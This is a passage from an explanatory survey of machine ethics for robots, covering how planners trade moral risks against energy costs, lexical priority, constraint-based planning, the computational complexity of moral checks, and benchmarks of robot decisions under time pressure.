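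Scheutz's intuition needs a qualification, because energy can matter morally depending on what it is needed for. If the battery might run out halfway to the hospital, the designers should include that danger in the risk of death from carrying. If another patient's ventilator runs on the same battery, using the energy also matters morally because that patient needs it. The intuition is most convincing for the remaining costs, such as the price of the electricity.

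One remedy is to discount ordinary costs when the moral stakes are high. If a death has a weight of 1,000, a robot that counted only 5 percent of its energy costs in an emergency would carry the person even at a cost of 4,000. But it would still refuse if the cost exceeded 20,000, and it would have to judge how grave the situation was before it could calculate. Scheutz points out that the moral values were supposed to solve the problem of making that judgment.

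An infinite weight, meant to stop energy from ever outweighing safety, gives the robot no reason to prefer the safer of two risky options. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so carrying and calling both have an infinite expected cost. Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* gives the example of a doctor choosing between three drugs that would all cure a fatal disease, but that have probabilities of 0.2, 0.01 and 0.00000001 of killing the patient themselves. With an infinite weight on death, all three drugs are rated equally good.

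If some option carries no risk, the infinite weight makes the robot choose it, even when the alternatives carry only a tiny risk and are far better in every other way. Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised the problem of risk for theories that forbid certain actions absolutely. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, summarise their main case. A skier is about to cause an avalanche, perhaps on purpose, that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. If killing an innocent person is infinitely bad, the slightest chance that the skier is innocent rules out shooting.

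### Four designs

Designers can avoid a single sum by setting a moral limit that the planner may not exceed, keeping moral and ordinary costs as separate objectives, or ranking the moral cost above all the others. The table applies each design to four versions of the wounded-person case. Each version lists the energy cost and the risk of death, first for carrying and then for calling.

| Carrying; calling | Single sum, death = 1,000 | Risk limited to 10% | Separate objectives | Risk of death ranked first |
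|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 and 5%; 5 and 30% | Carry | Carry | Undecided | Carry |
| 4,000 and 5%; 5 and 30% | Call | Carry | Undecided | Carry |
| 40 and 5%; 5 and 5.1% | Call | Call | Undecided | Carry |
| 40 and 12%; 5 and 30% | Carry | Neither | Undecided | Carry |

**A single sum** always gives an answer, and it responds to the size of both risks and costs. It goes wrong in the second row, where the energy cost outweighs a 25-point difference in the risk of death. It also gives odd results when harms are compared with each other. Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, note that if an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, ten injuries are exactly as bad as a death, which few people believe.

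**A limit on the planner** keeps the moral rule separate from the cost calculation. In *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021), the planner finds the policy, or complete plan of action, that does the task best among those that satisfy a moral principle. The principle can forbid certain states, allow breaches of duty up to a maximum total penalty, or restrict the robot to actions that a moral exemplar has demonstrated. Because the principle applies to the whole policy, the planner can avoid a step that is harmless now but leads to a violation later, which a filter that checks one action at a time would miss.

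Svegliato and colleagues also calculate the "price of morality," which is how much worse the robot does at its task because of the principle. In their simulations of a self-driving car, forbidding hazardous speeds made the car do 15 to 20 percent worse on three journeys. Following an exemplar who drove cautiously and avoided highways and crowded places made it do 30 to 94 percent worse. For the robot in the first row, the price is 35 units of energy. Publishing such figures would let people see how much a rule worsens performance before they decide whether to keep it.

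The researchers then asked seven experts in planning and robotics to make the car obey a set of speed rules, once by editing its reward function and once by defining a moral principle. With the principle, every expert produced the best policy that met the rules, taking 24 minutes on average. Editing the reward took 45 minutes, and most of the resulting policies either broke the rules by going too fast or were slower than necessary. The sample was small, and the task suited the new method because the rules allowed one kind of violation at most once on average, which is easier to write as a limit than as a reward.

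Every policy that the experts built with the moral principle contained exactly one expected violation, because the planner used its whole allowance to save time. A designer who limits the risk of death to 10 percent should expect the same. If one route carried a 5 percent risk and took 40 units of energy, and another carried a 9.9 percent risk and took 39, the robot would choose the second, nearly doubling the risk to save one unit.

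The limit also fails when nothing satisfies it, as in the last row of the table. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system "unrealizable" and advise developers to reconsider its design. This advice is good in a laboratory but doesn't help a robot already beside a wounded person.

With **separate objectives**, the planner doesn't have to convert between energy and lives. It gives each policy a list of scores and discards a policy only if another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. In all four rows, carrying is safer and calling uses less energy, so the planner discards neither. The scores describe the choice accurately, and a person could decide from them, but a robot acting alone needs a further rule to choose between the remaining policies.

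Kolker and colleagues base one on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea of hypothetical retrospection, which means judging a decision by how it would look afterwards from each possible outcome. Their method counts an outcome against an action if the outcome violates a moral theory, another action could have avoided the violation, and that other action was less likely to violate the theory. The robot takes the action least likely to end in such an outcome. Because carrying was safer than calling, the robot can be faulted if the wounded person dies after it has called and waited, but not if they die while it is carrying them. Calling therefore has a 30 percent chance of an outcome that counts against it, and carrying has none.

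The method's test case involves Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits, he has a 60 percent chance of dying in each of the two hours before his next delivery, or 84 percent overall. If he steals, there is a 30 percent chance that one of them dies and a 10 percent chance that both do, for an average of 0.5 deaths. A theory that counts deaths favours stealing, while a duty not to steal favours waiting. The method can represent both theories without converting theft into a fraction of a death, and it lets the people responsible for the system rank one theory above the other or rank them equally.

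In the case of the wounded person, however, retrospection does not account for how much safer one action is than another. In the third row, calling is only 0.1 points more dangerous than carrying, but every death after a call would count against calling, while no death during carrying would count against carrying. If a duty to avoid death takes priority over saving energy, the robot must carry the person however much energy that takes.

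**A ranking** has the same problem more directly. Scheutz mentions the dictum "rights trump utility", which he takes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. On Dworkin's view, as Smith reports it, nobody may infringe a person's rights to benefit society or spare it costs. This protects individuals when the combined interests of many others would outweigh theirs, as the football audience's outweighed Jones's. But neither option kills the wounded person, so a right not to be killed does not decide between them. If that were the only right in the ranking, the robot would choose by energy use and call. To get the verdicts in the table, designers have to rank the risk of death first, including deaths that the robot fails to prevent.

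A robot can implement such a ranking by giving each action two numbers and comparing the second only if the first are equal. In the first row, carrying gets (−0.05, −40) and calling gets (−0.30, −5), so carrying ranks higher. This avoids the tie that infinite weights produced. But a tiny difference in risk would still override any difference in energy, much as such differences would stop a vacuum-cleaning robot that ranked injury above everything else. In Smith's illustration, such a ranking forbids a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend with a headache, because the drive has a tiny chance of killing someone.

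### Ignoring small risks

One repair, which Smith credits to the philosopher Chad Lee-Stronach, lets the agent ignore any outcome whose probability falls below a threshold. Smith warns that this can make decision theory unstable and proposes ignoring sufficiently abnormal outcomes instead of improbable ones. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that no probability threshold works. If an absolute rule forbids any action with some chance of breaking it, it forbids almost every action. If it forbids only actions that are certain to break it, it almost never applies, because agents are almost never certain. If the threshold lies in between, two actions can each be acceptable when doing both is not.

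Suppose a hospital robot may take at most a 1 percent risk of killing a patient. Using a steep ramp carries a 0.7 percent risk, and so does skipping an equipment check. Each is allowed alone, but together they carry a risk of about 1.4 percent, which is over the limit. Whether the robot may do both depends on whether its software treats them as one plan or two. Planning over whole policies, as Svegliato and colleagues do, helps within one job, but the designers still have to decide whether the 1 percent limit applies to a job, a day or the robot's working life.

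The way designers describe outcomes can matter just as much. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) imagines two commanders who want to test identical missiles and ignore any outcome with a probability below 0.003. Each missile has a 0.004 probability of going astray. If the first does, it will hit a building with 100 civilians, so that commander may not fire. If the second does, it will hit either a building with 99 civilians or one with 101, and each of these outcomes has a probability of 0.002. Both fall below the threshold, so the second commander may fire. A robot's designers could make the same mistake by listing "dies on the stairs" and "dies in the lift" as separate outcomes.

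Barrington's alternative, filtered maximization, gives each outcome a separate value for duty. It removes any action whose expected duty value is too low, then picks the remaining action with the highest expected value overall. The filter uses the total expected breach, so splitting one outcome into two doesn't change the result. Svegliato and colleagues had already built something similar for engineering reasons, a limit on the total expected penalty.

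Judging by the table, a combined rule would avoid the worst results. The robot would keep the 10 percent limit, count a death as 1,000 when choosing among the options that pass, and take the least dangerous option if none pass. It would carry the person in every row except the third, where the difference in risk is trivial. It would also reject the route that nearly doubled the danger to save one unit of energy. Its choice could still change abruptly at the limit. If carrying cost 4,000, the robot would call at a risk of 9.9 percent and carry at 10.1 percent.

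### Can every moral theory become a utility function?

Some philosophers think the choice of design matters less than it seems, because any moral theory can be "consequentialized", or restated as an instruction to produce the best outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is done by ranking outcomes so that the ranking gives the same, or nearly the same, verdicts as the original theory. If a theory forbids breaking promises, for example, the new version counts a broken promise as a bad outcome. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (Schroeder 2017) describes a version of an absolute ban on lying in which each agent gives infinite disvalue to their own lies. If this method always worked, engineers could keep their utility-maximising planners and change only the values assigned to outcomes.

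Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, proves that it does not always work. He represents a moral theory as a function that picks out the permissible options from any finite set, and asks when those options are always the top ones in a single ranking of possible worlds. This requires three conditions, and familiar theories break each of them:

- **The verdict doesn't depend on who is choosing.** A theory of rights may forbid someone to kill one person even to stop somebody else from killing two. It tells each agent to avoid their own violations, so two agents facing the same pair of worlds should choose differently.
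- **Something is always permissible.** A theory with absolute prohibitions may forbid every option, but a complete ranking of a finite set always has a top.
- **If one option is right and another wrong, the second is never right while the first is available.** Suppose a theory permits any option with at least 80 percent of the best available well-being. When the options offer 100, 80 and 120, the cut-off is 96, so 100 is right and 80 is wrong. Replace 120 with 60, and the cut-off falls to 80, so both are right.

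The exception for prohibitions matters most for the care robot. A utility function will always select either giving the drug or withholding it, without indicating that both were forbidden. The robot needs that information to look for other options and to explain itself to the supervisor. The exception about who is choosing is less of an obstacle in engineering. Brown objects that if each agent maximises something different, there is no longer one good for everyone to maximise, but a manufacturer can give each robot its own function.

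Brown sets probability aside, but risk raises a further problem. The standard proof that an agent's preferences can be expressed as expected utilities assumes continuity, which means that if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. Suppose that in the best outcome the robot calls and the person lives, in the middle one it carries the person and the person lives, and in the worst it calls and the person dies. Continuity then implies that saving the energy is worth some small risk of death. A strict ranking of life over energy rules out any such risk, so assigning each outcome a single finite number cannot reproduce it.

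Even a successful translation gives engineers limited help. They need the original theory's verdicts to construct the ranking, so they can't use the ranking to work out what the theory's verdict on a new case should be. The translation also preserves only the verdicts, so a robot could not tell whether a cost of 3 came from violating a norm or from using electricity.

### Trade-offs that people refuse

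Many people would object to any exchange rate between energy and a life. In 1997, the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca studied such objections, using the term "protected values" for values that people refuse to trade for others, especially for money. In their experiments, people who refused such trades also tended to treat the amount of damage as irrelevant, to care more about their own part in the damage than about the total, and to feel angry when a trade was suggested.

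Philip Tetlock and colleagues showed in 2000 that people may condemn others just for considering a trade. Participants read about a hospital administrator who could either pay for an operation to save a boy's life or spend the money on the hospital's other needs. They judged him more harshly if he thought about it for a long time, even when he ended up saving the boy. When the choice was between two children who each needed the operation, they thought better of him for deliberating. Tetlock called the choice between a life and money a taboo trade-off and the choice between two lives a tragic one.

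The wounded person's case is a taboo trade-off because only energy use is weighed against a life. The military transport faces a tragic trade-off because it must choose between its wounded passengers and the missing soldiers. Designers therefore have a reason to treat the cases differently. They could use a limit to keep ordinary costs from outweighing serious danger, and weights when lives are at stake on both sides.

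However, these refusals are less absolute than they sound. Baron and Sarah Leshner reported in 2000 that people often became willing to compromise when asked to think of counterexamples, or when the harm to the protected value was small and improbable. Hospitals also have budgets, and no one spends everything they have on eliminating small risks. A strict ranking would therefore match what people say about protected values better than what they accept on reflection.

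### Priorities already in the model

A vision-language model that plans a robot's actions may have no explicit weights on values for a designer to set, but its choices still favour some values over others. In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) measured these preferences with a benchmark of 8,707 household scenes and 59,612 possible actions. In one scene, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching against the wall in tears. The robot could mop the floor, which puts safety first, or comfort her. Language models wrote the scenes and actions, predicted how the people affected would react, and used those reactions to label the value each action served.

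Han and colleagues asked ten models used in robotics for the most appropriate action. The models tended to favour safety and accommodation (fitting in with people's routines) over privacy, which is a questionable default for a robot with a camera in someone's bedroom.

The researchers then told the models which value to prioritise. When a model already favoured that value, it chose a suitable action in 65 to 80 percent of cases. When the value conflicted with the model's default, the model did so in 13 to 25 percent of cases, about as often as if it had picked at random. Misunderstanding the actions explains only part of this. Even when a model could correctly identify the value that an action served, it followed the conflicting instruction in at most 29 percent of cases.

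These models were small, and the result may not hold for the strongest ones. Those whose names give a size had eight billion parameters or fewer. The recent models in LUDIUS almost always obeyed house rules that reversed ordinary custom, but those rules named a specific action, such as serving children before elders. The model must work out which action "Prioritise privacy" calls for, and several actions in a scene may partly protect privacy.

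The scenes also don't show how much of one value a model would give up for another. Researchers could measure this by giving a model the wounded-person case and raising the energy cost of carrying until it switched to calling. A switch at 255 would imply a weight of 1,000 for a death. If the implied weight changed when they varied the risks or reworded the request, the model would not be trading energy against death at a consistent rate, and its designers could not predict when it would put saving energy first.

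Training can make a model follow stated priorities much better. Han and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-2B, one of the smallest models, on part of their benchmark. Its success on conflicting instructions rose from 18 to 78 percent in the remaining scenes, which came from the same generator and had the same kind of labels as the training scenes. On a separate test of choosing written replies that express a given value, it improved only from 48 to 53.5 percent.

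## How much knowledge and computation a moral decision takes

A robot needs facts to apply any weights, limits or rankings. To compare the patient's pain with a broken rule, the care robot has to estimate how long the pain will last and then do the calculation. Scheutz's seventh question is how a robot can cope with the knowledge and computation that an informed moral decision requires.

A robot lacks knowledge if it can't tell whom an action will affect, how badly, or how probably. It lacks computing power if it has those facts but can't work out the answer in a reasonable time. The care robot mostly lacks knowledge. It has two main options and two norms, which any processor can compare quickly, but it doesn't know when the connection will return or whether the patient has already swallowed something from the bedside drawer. A hospital robot with perfect records might lack computing power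 instead if it had to schedule the care of forty patients under two hundred rules.

### When finding out does harm

A robot that lacks knowledge can often gather it, but Scheutz points out that gathering information can itself be morally charged. In his example, the military transport vehicle could detour into enemy territory to assess the enemy's strength before deciding whether to rescue the missing soldiers, but this would put the wounded at risk.

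Suppose there are three wounded passengers and four missing soldiers, and the robot estimates a 40 percent chance that the enemy is weak. A rescue attempt saves everyone if the enemy is weak and kills everyone if the enemy is strong. If the vehicle drives on to the hospital, the wounded live and the missing soldiers die.

| Plan | Survivors if the enemy is weak | Survivors if the enemy is strong | Expected survivors |
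|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on to the hospital | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Attempt the rescue at once | 7 | 0 | 2.8 |
| Scout without risk, then decide | 7 | 3 | 4.6 |

Decision theorists define the value of information as how much the expected result improves when an agent can learn something before choosing. Here it is 4.6 − 3.0, or 1.6 lives. If scouting gave the right answer only 80 percent of the time, the expected number of survivors would be 3.92 and the value would fall to 0.92. Information that couldn't change the decision would have no value, so scouting would be pointless if the vehicle had too little fuel for a rescue.

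The last row assumes that scouting is safe. If the detour might destroy the vehicle, it is still the better choice by this calculation as long as the risk is below about 35 percent, or 23 percent with the less reliable report. Many people would object to exposing three wounded passengers to a risk of that size, because they would reach the hospital without the detour and the soldiers who might gain from it are not on board. If the robot must limit the danger to its passengers, it may have to decide without knowing how strong the enemy is.

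A robot therefore has to check its investigations against its norms, just as it checks its other actions. The care robot can ask the patient how bad the pain is with almost no effort or intrusion. Searching the bedroom for hoarded pills, or reading the patient's messages for signs of addiction, might reveal more but would invade the patient's privacy.

Scheutz also asks how much information a robot needs before it can make a sound decision. In principle, it should stop gathering information when the drawbacks of getting the next piece would outweigh the benefits. But the robot needs probabilities to calculate this, and it often lacks them. If the chance of a weak enemy were 45 percent instead of 40, attempting the rescue at once would save more people on average than driving on. Few robots could estimate such a chance to within five points.

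### How the options multiply

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) isolates the burden of computation by imagining an agent with an oracle that instantly reports the moral value of any course of action. To choose one action out of ten, the agent has to ask only ten questions. If it can combine actions, it has to ask about each combination, because two drugs may each be safe alone but dangerous together. Four actions give 15 combinations. If the order also matters, as when a patient should eat before taking a drug, there are 64 sequences. Ten actions give 1,023 combinations and 9,864,100 sequences.

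These figures assume that the agent performs no action twice. If it can repeat actions, choosing any of ten at each of eight steps, it has 100 million possible plans. A program that took a thousandth of a second to evaluate each plan would need about 28 hours to evaluate them all. Two more steps would increase this to nearly four months.

Each added norm doubles the number of subsets in a set of norms. Twenty norms have 1,048,576 subsets, and a robot looking for the largest set it can satisfy might have to check many of them for consistency. The 200 traffic rules that Censi and colleagues thought a city might need have more subsets than any computer could list. These counts overstate the work, though, because one check is enough if all the norms are consistent together, and many conflicts involve only two norms. Twenty norms form only 190 pairs, and 200 form 19,900.

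Checking norms in pairs misses some conflicts. Suppose a robot must never leave a patient alone, must fetch the medicine by nine, and must not ask visitors for help, but only a visitor could sit with the patient. The robot can satisfy any two of these norms, but not all three.

### What it costs to check a plan

Computer scientists sort problems into complexity classes according to how much time or memory they need as the input grows, usually in the worst case. Four classes matter here:

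- **P** contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.
- **NP** contains problems for which a program can quickly verify a "yes" if someone supplies the right evidence. It may be hard to find a schedule that gets every patient treated on time, but it is easy to check one.
- **co-NP** contains problems for which a program can quickly verify a "no" in the same way.
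- **PSPACE** contains problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, though it may need an exponential amount of time.

A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no program can solve the complete problems of the last three classes in polynomial time. Some even harder problems are undecidable, which means that no program can give the right answer in every case.

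Lindner and colleagues worked out the computational complexity of deciding whether a plan is permissible under each of their six ethical principles. The input is a finished plan and a planning problem in which actions and facts already have moral values.

| Principle | What the program must establish | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deontological | No action in the plan has a negative value | Time proportional to the plan's length |
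| Do no harm | Leaving out actions, in any combination, would not have prevented a harm | co-NP-complete |
| No instrumental harm; double effect | No harm is a means to the goal, whichever occurrences of its effects one deletes | co-NP-complete |
| Utilitarian | No reachable outcome is better | PSPACE-complete |
| Asimovian | No other plan avoids a harm that this one leaves | PSPACE-complete |

The do-no-harm principle shows why checking a plan can take so much computation. Proving that a plan of twenty actions violates the principle only requires naming the actions whose omission would have prevented the harm, but proving that it complies may require ruling out over a million combinations of omissions. Testing the actions one at a time isn't enough, because if a robot switches on two heaters and either alone would overheat the room, leaving out just one doesn't prevent the harm. Lindner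 and colleagues prove that checking is hard by building plans in which omissions can prevent the harm exactly when a given logical formula can be made true. A fast way to check plans would therefore also be a fast way to decide whether such a formula can be made true, which is an NP-complete problem.

Utilitarianism takes more computation because the program has to consider plans that the robot never proposed. The proof takes any planning problem and adds two actions, one that earns a point at any time and one that earns a second point only after the original goal has been reached. A plan that earns one point is then permissible only if the goal cannot be reached, so judging a plan by this principle is as hard as planning. The journal version, *Evaluation of the moral permissibility of action plans* (2020), gives the same ordering, in which utilitarianism takes the most computation and deontology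 the least.

The deontological check takes little computation partly because people have already made the moral judgments by labelling each action good, bad or neutral. The result also covers only checking an existing plan. A robot that has ruled out every forbidden action still has to find a way to its goal with the remaining ones, which is an ordinary planning problem and therefore PSPACE-complete.

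An earlier analysis by Reynolds, *On the Computational Complexity of Action Evaluations* (2005), reached a different ordering. Reynolds defined a condition that an action must satisfy under each of three ethical positions and analysed how long it would take to meet it. Hedonism, which evaluates actions by pleasure, was the least complex. Consequentialism and deontology fell into equivalent complexity classes, and both needed exponential time in the worst case. Stenseke and Balkenius, in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, take the conflict with Lindner and colleagues as a sign that researchers understand the subject poorly. Much of the conflict may come from the definitions, since how long a deontological evaluation takes depends on whether the program looks up an action's moral status or has to work it out.

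Stenseke's later survey supports this reading. A rule of the form "in situation X, do Y" takes almost no time to apply if the robot can recognise X and Y is right in every instance of X. If the robot must instead justify the rule by asking what everyone affected could accept, it has to predict how other agents will respond to one another, and many such problems are intractable. Stenseke concludes that the common claim that deontology is computationally simpler is false in many cases, and that the question has no straightforward answer.

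The problem is harder without the oracle, because the agent has to predict the consequences itself. One standard tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events make which others more or less probable. Calculating exact probabilities in such a network is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in NP, and so is approximating them, unless the network has a helpful structure such as a simple chain. Planning with incomplete observations is PSPACE-complete over a limited number of steps and undecidable over an unlimited number. Stenseke illustrates a related problem with a kindergarten that has fewer babysitters than children. The manager learns what a child is doing only while someone is watching, and the unwatched children keep getting into mischief. In general, even approximating the best way to divide the babysitters' attention is intractable. A care robot with several patients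 has much the same problem.

### Hard in the worst case

Stenseke concludes from results like these that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is probably right if "perfect" means finding the best answer quickly in every possible situation, but nobody needs such a machine. Assuming the usual conjectures, a worst-case result shows that every fast program fails on some inputs, but it doesn't show that those inputs are common. The satisfiability problem behind the do-no-harm proof is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely solve very large instances of it when they check computer chip designs.

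Stenseke accepts several of these limits. Small inputs cause no trouble, as with the 64 sequences of four actions. Many NP-hard problems are also "fixed-parameter tractable": the computing time grows very quickly with one feature of the input but slowly with the rest. Suppose a care robot's plan for the day has 500 steps, but only five could affect whether the patient gets a double dose. To apply the do-no-harm principle to that harm, a program needs to consider 32 combinations of omissions, not 2^500. It must still identify which five steps matter, which is the frame problem again.

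Worst cases matter more when someone can choose the inputs. The trickster who deceives Briggs's robot could also look for a request that would keep it calculating for hours.

Human beings face limits of the same kind, unless their brains can do something that computers can't. On this basis, Stenseke proposes a "Moral Tractability Thesis", which states that people's moral thinking has to be computationally feasible and that a moral theory meant to guide action should require only what its followers can compute. A nurse doesn't compare 100 million plans before giving someone a glass of water, and nobody blames the nurse for that. The complexity results therefore count against any theory that requires an agent, human or artificial, to find the best of all possible plans.

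However, settling for less than the best result raises a moral question. Computer scientists often accept an algorithm that guarantees a result within some fixed ratio of the optimum. If a robot rescuing people from a fire is guaranteed to achieve only half the optimum, it might save 50 people when it could have saved 100. Stenseke notes that someone has to justify how large a gap is acceptable, and that the acceptable gap may differ greatly from case to case.

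### Ways to do less work

Designers can replace a norm with one that is easier to check. Scheutz and Malle did not know how best to limit a robot's search for forbidden consequences, but they pointed to a 2014 proposal by Natasha Alechina, Mehdi Dastani and Brian Logan. Under this proposal, when a monitor can't observe enough to tell whether someone has broken a norm, designers derive the best approximation of that norm that the monitor can check perfectly.

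If a care robot cannot see whether its patient swallows two doses, its designers could replace "the patient must not take a double dose" with "never leave more than one dose within reach". The robot can check the new norm with one look at the bedside table, without reasoning about the patient's memory. The new norm is also stricter, since it stops a careful patient from keeping a pill box nearby. A looser substitute, such as raising an alarm when two pills disappear at once, would miss a patient who took them ten minutes apart. This method was designed to handle missing observations, so it reduces computation only when the substitute is also simpler to check.

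Restricting a robot to a narrow domain can reduce both the knowledge and the computation it needs. Stenseke observes that for a self-driving car, "do not harm others" mostly means avoiding collisions, whereas a social robot in a classroom could hurt people in countless ways that it can't recognise. Scheutz accepts that designers can also compute the answers in advance for a narrow domain, but rules this out for open worlds.

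A robot can also save its own conclusions as rules. Stenseke and Balkenius tested this in a simulation with ten situations, each offering several actions. The actions had values between −40 and 40, which the agent did not know at first. One algorithm tried every action in a situation, then compared all the results each time the situation came up again. The second took the first action that was good enough, which was faster but gave worse results. The third worked like the first until it had found the best action, then stored it as a rule. Over 300 decisions, the third algorithm reached the same optimal results as the first with a twentieth of the resources.

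The saving is real, but the simulation was ideal for it because the same ten situations kept recurring and the values never changed. The agent also learned by trying every action, including the worst. Stenseke and Balkenius recommend this only where no action has devastating consequences. Stenseke later described the general weakness of this approach as "optimistic conservatism", the hope that what worked before is still the best choice. The medication rule is also a stored conclusion, and it assumes that the supervisor will answer.

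People seem to handle this by relying on rules and occasionally reasoning beyond them. Sydney Levine, Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Fiery Cushman explain how with their theory of "resource-rational contractualism", in which morality aims at what everyone affected would agree to if they could negotiate. Real negotiation is slow, so people use approximations that take different amounts of effort. The easiest is to follow a familiar rule. It takes more effort to imagine the negotiation and ask what the others would accept. People should spend more effort when the stakes are high or the case is unusual. In 2025 Levine and a larger group proposed the same approach for AI systems in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*.

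Some evidence suggests that some moral procedures take more mental effort than others. Joshua Greene and colleagues reported in 2008 that giving people a second task to do slowed their utilitarian judgments but not their other judgments. This result doesn't show that people choose a procedure according to the stakes, and psychologists now dispute the sharp division between intuition and reasoning that such experiments are based on.

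The theory has sensible implications for the care robot. On an ordinary morning, the robot should follow the rule about permission without further thought. When the connection fails and the patient is in agony, it should ask what the supervisor and the patient would agree to if they could talk. If pain carries a penalty of 2 per hour, six minutes of reasoning adds a penalty of 0.2. The reasoning is worthwhile if it has more than a 1-in-15 chance of preventing a mistake with a penalty of 3. The robot can't do this calculation perfectly either, because finding the best way to divide thinking time among several problems is itself NP-complete. It therefore needs a rough rule for deciding when to reason instead of following its usual rules, and that rough rule will sometimes be wrong.

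### What training does to the burden

A trained neural network can answer a moral question in seconds without listing plans or subsets of norms. Stenseke argues that learning moves much of the work to an earlier stage. An agent can respond this quickly once it has learned the right response to a situation, but someone had to supply the examples and computing time for training.

Learning theory offers an estimate of how many examples this takes. Suppose the correct rule is one of *H* candidates, and the learner picks a candidate that fits all its examples. To have a probability of at least 1 − *δ* that the chosen rule is wrong in no more than a fraction *ε* of new cases, it needs about this many examples:

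*n* = (1/*ε*) × ln(*H*/*δ*)

In a simple hypothetical case, an action can have any of twenty features, such as causing pain or breaking a promise, and is forbidden if it has any of the features on an unknown list. There are over a million possible lists. For a 99 percent chance of getting the error rate down to 1 percent, the formula gives only about 1,850 examples. The computation is also easy, because the learner can start with all twenty features on its list and cross off each one that appears in a permitted action.

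Other kinds of rule are much harder to find. If the rule can be any logical formula of moderate size, no efficient method can learn it in general, provided that some widely used cryptographic assumptions hold. The guarantee also applies only if new cases come from the same source as the examples, which isn't true in an open world. Without any assumption about how new cases resemble old ones, learning is impossible. Stenseke gives the example of a program that predicts whether each of three days will be sunny or rainy. If all eight possible sequences are equally probable, every method is wrong half the time on average.

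Stenseke acknowledges that large models do far better than this theory can explain. They work because the world has patterns and because designers build in assumptions that fit those patterns. Stenseke thinks justifying those assumptions is the harder task in moral learning. For example, a model trained on cases from one hospital may learn that patients who ask for painkillers are usually exaggerating, and then apply this to everyone, quickly and with little computation.

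Training doesn't completely remove the computational burden. A network that does a fixed amount of work per answer can't solve every instance of a hard problem exactly, so some of its answers are in effect guesses. Models that reason step by step can do better by computing for longer, but this brings part of the burden back to the moment of decision.

Training helps most with general knowledge. A language model can draw on more pharmacology than any designer could write into a list of rules. But the care robot still has to look, ask or wait to find out whether this patient took a pill an hour ago or when this supervisor will be back, because those facts can't have been in the model's training data.

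## Reaching a decision before it is too late

A robot can have all the knowledge and computing power it needs and still find the right answer too late. Scheutz's eighth question is how a robot can reach an ethically sound decision within a time limit. For the care robot, the harm from delay grows gradually, as each extra minute of reasoning leaves the patient in pain for another minute. Other robots may have less than a second to decide.

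Scheutz gives the example of a self-driving car on a busy street. A boy chases his ball into the road, right in front of the car. The car calculates that it will probably hit him even if it brakes, so it prepares to swerve into a parked car, but there is a person inside. Swerving will probably kill that person, and staying on course will probably kill the boy. Scheutz doubts that the car would have suitable numbers for all the harms involved, or could obtain them in time.

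A robot's thinking has consequences because it takes time. Suppose the car is going 50 kilometres per hour, the boy is 10 metres away, and full braking slows the car by 8 metres per second every second. If the car brakes at once, it hits him at about 21 kilometres per hour. If it first spends half a second comparing its options, it hits him at about 43, and by then it may also be too late to swerve. The car would do better to brake immediately and reason as it slows, although hard braking leaves less grip for steering.

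A faster processor would shorten the delay. But a robot can also miss a deadline when each of its calculations finishes in good time.

### The robot that kept changing course

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tested a small wheeled robot, A, that uses simulation to predict what will happen to itself and others. A second robot, H, stood in for a human. H could not detect a virtual hole in the floor and drove straight towards it. Every half second, A's software simulated about 30 possible next actions, looking ten seconds ahead. If H was in danger, A chose the action that would leave H safest. A kept H out of the hole every time by driving into its path, so that H's own obstacle avoidance turned it away.

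The researchers then added a third robot, H2, which headed for the hole from the same distance as H, and ran this version 33 times. A saved at least one robot in about 58 percent of the runs. Winfield (2014) gives the counts in a blog post, reporting that A saved one robot in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. A had enough time to save one of them, but the videos showed that it sometimes started towards one robot, detected the danger to the other, turned towards that one, and reached neither.

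A calculated fast enough, but it ignored its previous decision. Every half second it compared the two rescues afresh, so it could keep reversing its choice. Starting afresh had helped when there was only H to save, because each new simulation corrected errors in the last prediction of H's path. When A did save a robot in the harder version, it was largely by luck, because small differences in position and timing meant that A detected one robot's danger first.

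Winfield and colleagues could have given A a rule for choosing between H and H2, but they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. This caution is reasonable for a rule such as favouring children over adults. But A needed only to pick one robot at random and stick with it, which is better than saving neither under almost any ethical theory. A reader of Winfield's post pointed out that robots in one of Asimov's later novels choose this way.

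A robot should be able to change its decision if one person reaches safety or a new danger appears, but it must account for the time that changing course would take. Suppose H and H2 will each reach the hole in five seconds, and A needs three seconds to reach either one, but they are in opposite directions. If A turns back after one second, it needs another second to return to its starting point and three more to reach the other robot, which leaves no time to spare, so if it turned back again it would save neither.

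### Thinking on a busy pavement

Tests such as NormAct and DESPITE score what a model decides, however long it takes. *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when the world keeps moving while the model is deciding. A simulated delivery robot follows 36 routes through five city maps, past pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signals, and trip, oil and water hazards. At each step, a vision-language model receives images and a description of the robot's situation, and chooses to move up to four metres, turn, or wait. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.6.

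They ran the most crowded version of each route in two ways. The simulation paused while the model was processing in one and continued in the other. A run counted as "safe" only if it reached the destination without any collision, hazard or traffic violation.

| Result over 288 runs | World paused | World moving |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it safely | 19.8% | 0.7% |
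| Collisions per run | 3.31 | 40.68 |
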